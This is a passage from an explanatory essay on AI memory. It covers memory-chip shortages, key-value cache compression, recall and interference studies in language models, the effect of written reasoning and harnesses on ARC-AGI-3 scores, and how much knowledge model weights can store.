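One proposal is to build similar stacks from flash, the memory used in solid-state drives. Ma and Patterson estimate that a flash stack could hold 512 gigabytes, about ten times as much as an HBM stack with the same read bandwidth. But flash responds slowly and wears out if written to too often. It would suit weights, or a library of documents that rarely changes, but not the cache of a live conversation, which grows with every token. Long-term storage may therefore become cheap sooner than working memory.

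### The shortage of memory chips

In 2026 a shortage of memory chips added to the design problem. Some memory chip prices rose tenfold in a year, according to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, and the shortage should last at least until new factories open in 2028. Analysts expect production capacity for DRAM, the main type of memory chip, to grow by only 50% from 2026 to 2028.

HBM is a form of DRAM, so manufacturers make it from the same limited supply of silicon wafers as other DRAM. Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem* cites a projection that AI data centres will use about 70% of the world's DRAM this year. Phone and computer makers have to compete for the rest. Motorola, for example, halved the storage in its latest Edge phone and still raised the price.

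It is less clear how much future supply AI companies have already bought. Hindustan Times reports that SK Hynix, one of the three main manufacturers, has sold all its DRAM and next-generation HBM through 2029. But Root.cz's *Nedostatek pamětí může trvat až do roku 2030, říká výrobce SK Hynix* reports only that long-term agreements cover more than half of its planned capacity for 2027 and 2028. The industry has often swung from shortage to glut, and Howell (2026), in *Beyond the Memory Cycle*, warns of possible overcapacity once the new factories are running.

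In practice, the memory shortage limits how many people can use long windows, and at what price, much more than it limits the length of one person's window. The 100-megawatt data centre described earlier has about 12 million gigabytes of GPU memory. If none of that memory were used for weights, it could hold about 280,000 full windows for Llama 3.1 70B. One such window fits on a single chip, but a service with tens of millions of simultaneous users could not offer one to everybody.

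### Whether more working memory improves a model

The best test compares transformers with recurrent models, such as the LSTM, whose working memory cannot grow. Recurrent models store all earlier text in a state of fixed size (*StateX*, 2025), so a longer text takes up no more memory. But everything the model might use later has to fit in that same space.

Researchers often test such models on associative recall. *State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* (2024) gives the example "c 2 a 5 d 1 b 4 a". Each digit is the value of the letter before it, so the correct answer after the final "a" is 5.

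A counting argument shows why the size of the state matters. Suppose a list gives each of 1,000 names one of 1,000 values, and the model reads the list before it learns which name it must look up. There are 1,000<sup>1,000</sup> possible lists. If two of them leave the model in the same state, it will give the wrong answer for at least one name on one of them. To be right every time, it needs a different state for every list, which takes

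1,000 × log<sub>2</sub> 1,000 ≈ 10,000 bits

*Simple linear attention language models balance the recall-throughput tradeoff* (2024) proves a lower bound on the state that any recurrent model needs for exact recall, and no training method can get around this limit. In the paper's experiments with several designs, enlarging the state improved recall within every design. But designs with equally large states differed in how well they recalled, so software affected how much use a model got from the same memory.

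*State Space Models are Provably Comparable to Transformers in Dynamic Token Selection* proves that a kind of recurrent model can solve associative recall with a number of weights that grows only very slowly with the size of the vocabulary. But the weights stay the same for every list, so the model still needs working memory to hold the information about a particular list while reading it.

Trained language models show the same weakness. In 2024 Samy Jelassi and colleagues gave models a list of names and telephone numbers and asked for one person's number. Once the list was long enough, a transformer with 410 million weights did better than Mamba, a recurrent model with 2.8 billion. Mamba's extra weights, which serve as long-term storage, did not make up for its fixed working memory.

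This is strong evidence that memory size limits recall, but recall is only one part of intelligence. Albert Gu and Tri Dao, who designed Mamba, reported in 2023 that a version with about three billion weights matched transformers twice its size on standard language tests. Most of those tests use short passages and require little exact recall. So a modest amount of working memory, used well, seems to be enough for many tasks. More memory helps when the answer depends on a detail that the model could not have predicted would matter.

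Combining recurrence and attention can reduce the memory needed for some tasks. *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models* (2026) analyses a more complicated version of associative recall. To solve it, a purely recurrent model needs a state that grows with the number of possible words, and a pure transformer needs a working memory that grows with the length of the text. A small hybrid can solve it with a small working memory, because its recurrent part extracts what it needs from the long text and its attention part only has to process the end.

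### How software shrinks the cache

The most common way to shrink the cache is to let several attention heads share keys and values. Llama 3.1 70B computes 64 queries for each token in each layer but stores only 8 keys and 8 values. Without this sharing, its cache would be eight times as large, and a full context window would take 344 gigabytes, more than a Rubin GPU can hold.

DeepSeek's earlier models instead store a short compressed list of numbers for each token and expand it into keys and values when needed. The extra multiplication is usually worthwhile on a chip whose arithmetic units are mostly idle. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* describes tests by DeepSeek in which models with shared heads performed slightly worse than models with ordinary attention, and models with compression performed slightly better.

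The table compares the caches of four models at 32,768 tokens. The figure for DeepSeek R1, which uses compression, comes from *BOOST* (2026), and the others follow from the formula.

| Model | Weights | Cache for one user |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15 GB | 1.9 GB |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 16 GB | 4.3 GB |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 140 GB | 10.7 GB |
| DeepSeek R1 | 670 GB | 1 GB |

The largest model has the smallest cache, so a model's size is a poor guide to what its working memory costs.

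In sparse attention, the model scores the earlier tokens with a quick calculation, then applies full attention only to those with the highest scores. This reduces how much the chip reads and calculates, but on its own it does not reduce how much the chip stores, because the model may use an entry for a later token even if it skipped that entry for the current one.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) combines sparse attention with compression and mostly one-byte numbers. DeepSeek estimates that the cache for a million tokens is about 2% of the size it would be with 8 key-value heads of size 128 and two-byte numbers. The same reduction would shrink an 80-layer model's cache from 328 gigabytes to less than 7. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* shrinks the cache further by sharing one cache across layers and storing its main part in four-bit numbers.

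A fiftyfold reduction in cache size through software is far larger than the 50% growth in DRAM production capacity expected by 2028, but it doesn't reduce the memory that the weights need. Compression can also lose details, so a million-token window in one model may not be as good as a window of the same length in another.

### Dettmers and Fu on the limits of hardware

Tim Dettmers, a researcher known for methods that let models run with numbers stored in fewer bits, argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (December 2025) that the difficulty of moving data will soon stop progress. Useful computation has to move distant pieces of information to one place and then combine them. Smaller transistors greatly reduce the resources needed to combine information, but they help less with moving it, which he says takes resources that grow with the square of the distance. This is why a processor's larger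 caches are slower than its smallest one, although they use the same technology. He wrote that a manufacturer could easily build a chip that performs 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second, but no memory could supply it with data fast enough to make it useful.

The second part of his argument is that steady improvements in AI require exponentially growing resources. For years, exponentially better GPUs made up for this, but he believes that their performance per dollar peaked around 2018. Later gains came from changes that manufacturers can make only once, such as adding HBM or moving from 16-bit to 8-bit and then 4-bit numbers. Improvements in how chips are connected might run out in 2026 or 2027. He also thinks that the transformer is close to physically optimal, so new designs will not help much. He concluded that "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling" remained, which would put the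 end between December 2026 and December 2027.

Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU programs at Together AI, replied within days. According to the company's *Yes, AGI Can Happen* (2025), he argued that developers use existing chips badly. Leading training runs achieve only about 20% of the chips' peak arithmetic speed, and inference often achieves less than 10%. He added that the models of the time had been trained on old hardware, so they did not yet show the effect of much larger clusters of new chips.

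Fu's figure for inference is weaker evidence than it looks. SemiAnalysis' *Model FLOPs utilization* explains that arithmetic use is naturally low during generation because the chip is waiting for memory. The share of bandwidth in use is often a fairer measure, it says, and a chip that uses 5% of its arithmetic speed may already be using nearly all its bandwidth. The low figure would then be an example of the problem Dettmers described, and better programming could recover the other 95% only by reducing the data each token needs.

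Some hardware capacity is also wasted. Chen's H100 left most of its bandwidth unused, and *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time* (Shan, Quilici and Chen, 2026) reports a hundredfold improvement in running DeepSeek's V4 model within 26 days. If the chips and conditions stayed the same, the first day's software achieved at most 1% of what the chips could do. A gain this large reflects how poor the first version was more than how much a mature system could still improve.

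If Fu is right, training could speed up at most fivefold, from 20% to 100% of peak speed, and no real system reaches 100%. By the scaling law described earlier, five times as much compute would reduce the avoidable part of a model's loss by about 22%. That is worth having, but developers can obtain it only once, so it would delay the limit Dettmers predicts without removing it.

Dettmers's argument is weakest where it rules out better software. Shrinking the cache fiftyfold greatly reduces the data a machine has to store and move, which he considers the decisive constraint, even though it does not make the model more intelligent. Rubin also has 2.4 times the bandwidth of the B200, although a faster chip is not necessarily a better one per dollar, and the rising price of HBM supports him on that point. If he is right about both chips and software, hardware is the main limit on AI, but developers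 could not expect cheap new hardware to make a nearly human system much more capable.

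## Why models fail to use what they hold, and what notes change

More memory can correct a mistake only if the system made it because information was missing. A transformer language model keeps every token of a short prompt in its key-value cache, so missing information cannot explain a wrong answer about that prompt. The model must have failed to find the relevant items or to use them correctly, and extra memory chips would fix neither problem.

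### Letters that a model holds but confuses

In *Language Models Share a Readout Bottleneck in Working Memory*, Gong (2026) gave the N-back test to 15 models with 70 million to 14 billion weights. Each sequence had 24 consonants, and the model had to mark whether each one matched the letter N places earlier. The prompt included three solved examples and showed the correct answer for every earlier letter, so one mistake could not lead to another. Some letters were lures, which repeat an earlier letter at the wrong distance. In a 2-back test with the letters K, T, R, K, the last K is a lure because the earlier K is three places back.

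Gong scored the models by their sensitivity, *d*′. It depends on the hit rate, which is the share of real matches that the model reports, and on the false-alarm rate, which is the share of other letters that it wrongly reports as matches:

*d*′ = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

Here *z* converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations from the middle of a bell curve. A model that guesses scores 0. The median score fell from 2.57 at N = 1 to 0.91 at N = 4 and 0.52 at N = 6. The score of the largest model, Qwen2.5-14B, fell from 4.28 to 1.15. At N = 2, the models typically reported a match for 79% of lures that were one place off, but for only 4% of other non-matching letters. People also do worse as N grows and make most of their false alarms on lures.

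There are two likely explanations. Attention may be too diffuse to separate neighbouring letters, so the model reads the wrong one. Or attention may focus on the right letter, but information from the other letters mixes with it and makes the answer wrong.

Gong identified the attention heads that mattered most by running a model on two sequences with opposite answers, copying one head's output from the first run into the second, and measuring how far the answer shifted. When a model missed a real match, its most important heads had usually attended to the right place. In the median model, they had attended elsewhere in only 16% of misses at N = 2 and 7% at N = 3.

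Gong also trained a simple classifier to read the models' internal activations. At N = 2, it separated real matches from lures almost perfectly, and it recognised 95% of the lures that the models had wrongly called matches. The models' own answers ranked a real match above a lure only 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models had therefore computed where the matching letter was but made little use of that information.

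The attention result is weaker for Qwen2.5-14B, the largest model and the closest to those in use today. Its main heads attended elsewhere in 68% of misses at N = 2 and 51% at N = 3. Larger models spread the task over more heads, so following a few heads may show less.

Changing the models' internal activations gave clearer evidence. When Gong sharpened the attention of the three most important heads, *d*′ rose by a median of only 0.05. Removing half of the information that identified each competing letter, while leaving the correct letter's information intact, raised *d*′ by 0.60 and helped in 42 of 43 combinations of model and N. At N = 2 and 3, the median false-alarm rate fell from 23% to 9%, while the hit rate stayed close to 80%. By the formula above, *d*′ therefore rose from about 1.6 to 2.3. Removing a random component of the same size had almost no effect.

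Qwen2.5-14B improved from 1.60 to 3.38 at N = 3, higher than its unaided score at N = 2. The method can't improve real systems because it requires knowing the correct letter in advance, but it shows that the models did better with less information in memory.

A transformer can learn to do this task well. Gong trained small two-layer transformers only on N-back, and they scored between 6.4 and 7.2 at every N up to 6. The large models had far more layers and weights, but they had not learned an equally good method from training on general text.

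Memory size did limit one of the other designs. An LSTM with a state of 32 numbers fell from 8.2 at N = 1 to 1.8 at N = 6, while one with 512 numbers solved every version. A more recent recurrent design with 512 numbers still fell from 8.2 to 2.9, so a larger state was not always enough.

None of the 15 models was a frontier model or wrote out any reasoning before answering, and the newest came out in 2024. A current reasoning model could list the letters, number them and count back. Gong's results are therefore about what a model can do with the contents of its memory in a single pass.

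### Old values that compete with new ones

Suppose a nurse records a patient's blood pressure as 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 at discharge. Someone who wants the latest reading has to ignore the first two. Psychologists use the term proactive interference for cases where earlier information disrupts the recall of newer information.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) tested language models on a longer version. The text listed values for 46 categories, such as "visual art" or "tools", and updated each category between 3 and 400 times in mixed order. The model then had to give the last value for each one. Accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of updates, and the smaller models fell to almost zero. Most wrong answers were outdated values, but under the heaviest load the models increasingly gave words that had never appeared in the text.

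A longer text is harder to search, so Wang and Sun also kept the length fixed and varied how many categories the model had to report. They scored each category separately, and Llama 4 Maverick was right nearly 100% of the time with two categories and less than 5% of the time with all 46.

Among 30 openly available models, larger ones resisted interference better, while the length of the context window made no detectable difference. Size and window length together explained only 26% of the variation. Mixture-of-experts models performed no better, and often worse, than ordinary models with the same total number of weights. Wang and Sun suspect this is because such models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. If so, the computation a model applies to each token matters more here than how much it can hold. More hardware could therefore help by making it possible to train and run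 larger models.

Telling the models to forget the earlier values improved accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and many of the wrong answers were then values from just before the instruction. Wang and Sun got much better results by inserting a made-up exchange in which someone had already asked for the values and received an answer, so that the remaining updates looked like a new task. With this addition, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it had done before at 30 to 45. However, the exchange makes the model neglect everything before it, including facts the model might still need.

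*Learning to Forget* (2026) attributes interference from outdated entries to the design of standard attention, in which every cache entry takes part in every calculation and nothing switches off the outdated ones. A trained model can still give an outdated entry almost no weight, so the design makes interference likely but not inevitable.

Wang and Sun's tests ended in May 2025, and newer models do much better on a related test, MRCR. In this test, a long conversation contains several nearly identical requests, such as eight for a poem about the same animal, and the model must reproduce the reply to one of them, say the third. In March 2026, *Long Context Benchmarks* compared three models that all advertised windows of a million tokens. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, the programmer Simon Willison reported its score on OpenAI's eight-request version of the test.

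| Model | Length of text, tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% |

Both sources are second-hand, and the versions of the test may differ, but the gap between the two OpenAI models is probably too large for that to explain. A longer window can't explain it either, because both models were tested at the same lengths. More compute in training may have contributed, along with better methods. Wang and Sun's suggestion that weak resistance to interference is inherent to transformers now looks too strong, although this test used only eight competing items and theirs used hundreds.

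Models can also hold information in a form they use badly. In Haznitrama and colleagues' box-searching task, every model received a full record of its earlier moves. GPT-5 scored 0.631 when it saw the boxes only as a picture and 0.989 when the picture came with a written description, which added no information about the state of the search. People did nearly as well with pictures alone as with both, and mostly had trouble remembering.

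### Keeping a running total

The clearest evidence that written notes help comes from a test of simple arithmetic. In *WMIP*, Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models short problems about people who gain, lose or give away points. In one, Leo and Carol start with 15 points each and James with 18. Carol gives Leo 2 points, Leo loses 2, then he loses 3 more, and the model has to say how many he has left.

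The models answered 84.9% of single-step sums correctly. When they had to give only the final number after three to seven updates, they were right 31.7% of the time. With 50 or more updates, no model exceeded 10%. Every update remained in the prompt, so the models again had all the information they needed.

Hou and colleagues then gave the models up to 512 tokens instead of 16 and told them to think step by step and put the answer on the last line. Accuracy on the same problems rose to 88.0%. For Leo, a model can write

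15 + 2 = 17, 17 − 2 = 15, 15 − 3 = 12

and each step needs only the previous result and one more update.

The overall figures exaggerate the improvement, because some models didn't follow the instruction to give only a number and ran out of room. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0 out of 60 this way, and 60 out of 60 once it had space. But models that mostly followed the instruction also improved. GPT-4.1 went from 49 to 60, and Llama 3.3 70B from 31 to 60. GPT-5.2, with its reasoning switched off, went from 56 to 60. On longer problems with 10 to 100 updates, however, it solved only 21 of 140 without written steps.

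In one variant of the test, the question was about a person whose score never changed, so the model only had to copy a number from the start of the prompt. Nine of the smaller models gave 95 properly formatted answers to these questions, and 86 of the answers were wrong. The changes to other people's scores were probably enough to cause these errors, even with no total to track.

### What written steps make possible

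Some problems need written steps because a transformer has a fixed number of layers. In 2023 William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal proved that a circuit of fixed depth can imitate any single pass of a transformer whose numbers have limited precision. The number of components in the circuit grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. A single pass of such a transformer therefore cannot solve any problem that circuits of this kind cannot solve.

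Following a ball hidden under one of five cups is probably such a problem, although nobody has proved it. Suppose the ball starts under cup 1 and someone swaps cups 1 and 3, then 2 and 4, 3 and 5, 1 and 2, and finally 2 and 5. A model that writes down the ball's position after each swap produces

3, 3, 5, 5, 2

The same swaps in reverse order would leave the ball under cup 4, so the model can't find the ball just by counting how often each cup moved. Leo's points are easier to total, because a circuit of fixed depth can add any number of gains and losses at once.

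In a second paper, Merrill and Sabharwal proved that how much a transformer gains from writing intermediate tokens depends on how many it can write. If the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, the gain is small. If it grows in proportion to the length, a slightly generalised transformer can follow the cups, and can do any other task that needs only a fixed amount of memory while reading the input once. If it grows polynomially, transformers can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

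Besides allowing more steps, the written tokens serve as memory. The cup problem needs very little of it, since only the latest position matters. Other problems need a long record, which has to fit in the context window.

These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. They also concern inputs of unlimited length, whereas a model with enough layers can process a list of fixed length without notes. It could combine neighbouring swaps into pairs, then combine the pairs, and so on, finishing 1,024 swaps in ten rounds. An 80-layer model probably has enough layers for that. So when a model makes a mistake after five updates to Leo's score, the cause is that it has not learned a reliable way to solve the problem in one pass, not that the theorems rule this out.

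Writing out steps can also hurt performance. In Wang and Sun's test, reasoning models did no better than ordinary ones in three of four comparisons, and some reached their output limit before answering. Haznitrama and colleagues found that switching reasoning off improved scores on multiple-choice matrix puzzles presented as text, apparently because long reasoning gave the model more chances to be misled by the wrong options. Letting models keep notes had mixed effects in their tests. A model's outdated notes can interfere with its current ones, just as old values do, so it matters which notes stay in the context.

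### The same model with different notes

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by acting and watching what happens. People can solve all the games. A model's score depends on how many levels it completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) reported that the harness used for the official tests discarded the model's private reasoning after each action, so the model had to work out the game again before every move. The harness also deleted the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters.

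OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the deletion with compaction, summarising a long conversation and continuing from the summary. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI's version had a limit of 175,000 tokens, but most of the text was game grids in which each character is one token, so the model had almost as much space as before. OpenAI was testing its own model and had an obvious interest in a higher score.

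ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, then tested GPT-6 Astra both ways in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's private reasoning between requests and uses compaction. The headline scores were 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, but they came from different reasoning settings. The table compares the harnesses at the same setting and gives the cost of each run to the nearest thousand dollars.

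| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The weights were the same throughout, so the difference must come from the harness, apart from chance variation between runs. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, which may partly explain why Astra did worse with low effort than with none on the Standard harness. Even so, the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 percentage points at every setting.

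The evidence that memory alone caused the gap is weaker. Astra had memory on the Standard harness too, and used it well. It wrote compact notes such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", which recorded the turn, the player's position and whether the player was carrying anything. But it lost the reasoning behind them. OpenAI says it trains its models with access to their earlier reasoning, so the Standard harness also put Astra in an unfamiliar situation. With effort set to "none", there should have been little private reasoning to preserve, but the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Compaction or some other feature of the adapter probably also contributed.

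ARC Prize believes the two results measure different things. The Standard harness allows a fair comparison between companies, and ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games on it. The adapter measures how well a model works with the tools its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also warns that the games have fixed rules and clear goals, unlike most of the real world, and it does not claim that Astra is AGI.

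Astra needed a different program around it to score higher. The low scores matter as much to the hardware claim as the high ones, because anyone who had seen only the Standard result could have wrongly concluded that the model had to be larger or faster.

### Keeping the text outside the window

A more radical approach leaves most of the information out of the context window. In *Recursive Language Models* (2025), Alex Zhang, Tim Kraska and Omar Khattab stored a long text as a variable in a Python program. The model was given only the question and a short description of the text. It could write code to search the text or cut it into pieces, and could send a piece to another copy of the model with a new question.

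Working through a Python program let models handle texts up to about a hundred times as long as their context windows. It also helped with texts short enough to fit. In one task, GPT-5 received a list of entries by many users, about 32,000 tokens long, and had to find every pair of users whose entries met certain conditions. It scored less than 0.1% when it read the list directly and 58% when it used the program.

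Memory explains only part of the improvement, because a program can also check every pair without making mistakes, while a model that reads the list has to do that work itself. Tufa Labs' winning entry in a mid-2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition has the same advantage. It turns the state of each game into Python variables, which a small open model examines by writing and running code (ARC Prize, 2026). In both cases, ordinary software keeps the information unchanged and the model retrieves only the part it needs, which reduces the interference Gong and Wang and Sun found.

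### Which of these gains need more hardware

All the improvements from notes and harnesses came from software, used the same weights and could run on the same chips. Some also reduced compute. OpenAI's two settings cut GPT-5.6 Sol's output tokens to about a sixth, because the model no longer had to work out each game from scratch before every move. ARC Prize found that the adapter used 49% fewer tokens when Astra solved the same game at the same effort setting with both harnesses, and that its runs took less than a third of the time overall.

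Written steps need more compute and, above all, more time. Suppose a prompt like Leo's has 150 tokens, and a model with 70 billion weights writes 100 tokens of working before its answer. The number of tokens it processes rises by about two-thirds. But the chip has to produce those 100 tokens one at a time, so the answer on a B200 would take almost two seconds instead of a few hundredths of a second. A faster machine would shorten the wait. Storing a text outside the window can also take more compute, since the model may call many copies of itself to answer one question.

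Better weights are the hardest case to classify. Larger models resist interference better, and GPT-6 Astra handles a million tokens far more reliably than GPT-5.4 did. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from extra compute in training, but the hardware helped by producing weights that use the context better rather than by making the context larger.

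## Long-term storage: what a model keeps and whether keeping more makes it smarter

When a conversation ends, the machine usually discards the key-value cache, and anything the model worked out is lost unless it was saved elsewhere. A language model's weights hold what it learned in training. Files and databases hold text that a program can search and copy into the context window. A system could also keep learning after its release, improving at an office job over six months as a new employee would. Files sit on cheap disks, while weights take up expensive fast memory. Learning after release would need little extra disk space or memory, but it is what current systems do worst.

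### How much the weights hold

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured how much a model's weights can store by training small models on biographies of invented people. Each person had a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer. There were 67,200 possible birth dates, so storing one takes log<sub>2</sub> 67,200, or about 16 bits, and a whole biography, excluding the name, takes about 48 bits. The researchers varied the number of people and calculated from each model's predictions how much it had stored.

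The models held about two bits per parameter, or weight. At that rate, 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits, which the researchers estimate is more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and English textbooks. But the models reached two bits only when each fact appeared about 1,000 times in training. When each fact appeared 100 times, they held one bit per weight. When useless text made up seven-eighths of the training data and each useful fact appeared 100 times, the models stored only a twentieth as much useful knowledge as they did without it. With a special marker in front of every useful passage, they stored half as much.

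Rounding the trained weights to 8 bits each did not reduce the model's capacity, but rounding them to 4 bits cut it to 0.7 bits of knowledge per weight. A byte of memory therefore holds one bit of knowledge with 16-bit weights, two with 8-bit weights and 1.4 with 4-bit weights, so using 8-bit instead of 16-bit weights can double the knowledge that fits on the same chip.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, found a higher capacity, about 3.6 bits per weight, by training models on random strings instead of facts. Each string had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, which is 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random tokens follow no pattern, so any improvement in the model's predictions must come from memorising. The amount memorised rose with the amount of training text and then levelled off. Doubling the precision of the weights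 from 16 to 32 bits raised the average capacity only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight.

The two teams counted different things, which probably explains most of the gap. One team used random strings, which looked the same every time they appeared, and gave the model credit for each token it predicted better than chance. Allen-Zhu and Li's models also had to learn English sentences and connect each detail to a name, however the text phrased it. Capacity therefore depends on the kind of content, and experiments with random labels in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) gave only 0.78 bits per weight.

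Llama 3.1 70B, the earlier example, would hold 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> bits at two bits per weight and 2.5 × 10<sup>11</sup> at 3.6. That is 18 to 32 gigabytes of information in a 140-gigabyte file. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, so even the higher figure works out to less than 0.02 bits per token of training text. The cache, by comparison, takes 327,680 bytes for each token in the window. The weights may reproduce a famous speech word for word, but they can hold only general patterns and frequently repeated facts from most of the training text.

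Comparisons with the brain can't settle whether this is enough, because estimates of the brain's capacity vary so widely. Llama has stored at least 140 times as much as a person if one estimate of a billion bits for an adult brain is right, but less than a 3,000th as much if Moravec's estimate of 100 terabytes is.

### A machine that only looks up answers

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine with nothing but storage. Its programmers write down every possible typed conversation of up to an hour in which one of the two speakers always replies sensibly. When an interrogator types a first remark, the machine finds a conversation on its list that begins with that remark and types the reply that follows. When the interrogator answers, the machine finds a conversation that begins with all three remarks, and so on. It would pass Turing's test without working anything out. Block thought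 it would be no more intelligent than a toaster, because all the intelligence in its answers belonged to the people who wrote the list.

The usual objection is that the list would be impossibly long. Suppose the interrogator types only 200 words, or about 1,000 letters. Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that each letter of English text carries roughly one bit of information, since the earlier letters make most continuations unlikely. The interrogator might therefore plausibly type about 2<sup>1,000</sup>, or 10<sup>301</sup>, different things, while the observable universe has only about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Each extra letter roughly doubles the number of possibilities, so doubling the machine's storage would let it handle only one more letter.

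Block could reply that he never claimed anybody could build the machine. He was attacking the idea that behaving intelligently is all there is to being intelligent, and that argument needs only a machine that is possible in principle. If physics allowed larger memories, the machine would behave intelligently while only looking up its answers. As a point about the meaning of "intelligence", this seems right. Legg and Hutter's definition counts only the goals an agent achieves, so by that definition the machine would be intelligent within its hour. Anyone who agrees with Block therefore has to reject the definition or add to it.

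The objection is decisive for real machines. In 2007 the computer scientist Stuart Shieber used it to defend Turing's test. He argued that a machine small enough to exist could not get through a reasonably long conversation by looking up replies in a list, so passing the test is good evidence that a machine does something better. A real machine has to handle far more situations than it can store, so it must find patterns that apply to cases it has never seen.

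### Whether memorising gets in the way of reasoning

In 2019, the AI researcher François Chollet, who devised the original ARC puzzles, proposed a definition of intelligence that excludes Block's machine. He argued that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its experience and prior knowledge into skill at unfamiliar tasks. If two players reach the same strength at a new game, one after playing it a hundred times and the other after a million, the first is more intelligent by this definition. ARC-AGI-3 reflects this idea by giving higher scores to players who need fewer actions.

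A larger store helps less under Chollet's definition, which treats stored knowledge as a head start and corrects for it. But stored knowledge also helps people learn. Someone who speaks Spanish picks up Italian faster than someone who speaks only Finnish. And a patient will reasonably prefer a knowledgeable doctor who learned slowly to a beginner who learns quickly. The definition is more useful for predicting how a system will deal with something new than for predicting what it can do today.

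Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested in an October 2025 interview with Patel that memory may do harm. He argued that people are bad at memorising, which forces them to look for general patterns, while language models can recite so much that their memorised material interferes with this. He wanted researchers to remove most of a model's knowledge and keep a "cognitive core" that can reason and look things up when it needs to. He guessed that about a billion weights might be enough. The mnemonist S., who memorised a table of numbers without noticing its pattern, is an example of the problem Karpathy described.

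Morris and colleagues found something similar in language models. When they trained models on small sets of real text that fitted into the weights, the models memorised individual passages. Performance on new text began to improve only once the data exceeded the models' capacity. They suggest that a model which can no longer store passages separately has to share information between them, and so learns what they have in common. This supports Karpathy's reasoning, but the trillions of tokens used to train large models such as Llama already far exceed what their weights can hold, so reducing their capacity might not make them generalise any better.

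Jack Merullo and colleagues at the company Goodfire tried a more direct test in 2025. They deleted the components of a trained model's weights that mattered for only a few inputs. The edited model could reproduce almost none of the training passages it had memorized. Its scores on logical reasoning stayed between 95 and 106% of their original level, so the deletion had little effect on reasoning. Its scores on arithmetic and on factual questions answered without a source fell to between 66 and 86%. The model had apparently been doing some of its arithmetic by recalling memorized results.

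*HRM-Text* (2026) describes a compact recurrent model that did well on two mathematics tests without the broad factual knowledge that models usually gain from training on trillions of tokens. This is evidence that a model can reason well with less factual knowledge, but not that having less knowledge improved its reasoning.

### What extra storage has added

Several experiments have let a small model match a much larger one by giving it more to look up. In 2022 Sebastian Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind connected a model with 7.5 billion weights to a database of two trillion tokens. For each piece of text, a program found similar passages in the database and gave them to the model, along with the text that followed each passage. The model predicted a large collection of varied text about as well as GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. However, Tobias Norlund and colleagues reported in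 2023 that such gains come largely from words shared by the test text and the retrieved passages, which is closer to copying than to understanding.

Other researchers have put the extra storage inside the model, as a large table of weights, and the model uses only a few entries at a time. In 2024, Vincent-Pierre Berges and colleagues at Meta added 128 billion such weights to a model with 1.3 billion ordinary ones. The combined model answered factual questions almost as well as Llama 2 7B, which took about ten times as much compute to train. *Pretraining with hierarchical memories* (2025) combines a model of 160 million weights with 4.6 billion weights of memory, for less than 1.7 times the compute of training the small model alone.

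Models do seem to need more weights to store more facts. In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Bojie Li (2026) put more than a thousand factual questions to about 200 models, some as obscure as the research field of a little-cited computer scientist. Among open models, accuracy rose almost linearly with the logarithm of the number of weights. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of weights predicted accuracy better than the number used for each token, which suggests that storage matters more than computation for recalling facts. Strikingly, newer models did no better than older ones of the same size, although other abilities have improved rapidly at a fixed size. Li argues that better methods can compress a skill, but a model can't work out an isolated fact, such as the year a contest began, from other facts. The study has a single author, who works at a company, and it has not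 settled how much post-training affects the scores.

None of this shows that storage makes a model better at reasoning. The best evidence that it does comes from Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026) in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*. They noticed that a transformer uses its early layers for work that a lookup table could do. For example, when a model processes "Diana, Princess of Wales", it first treats "Wales" as the country, then as part of a title, and identifies the right person only after about six layers.

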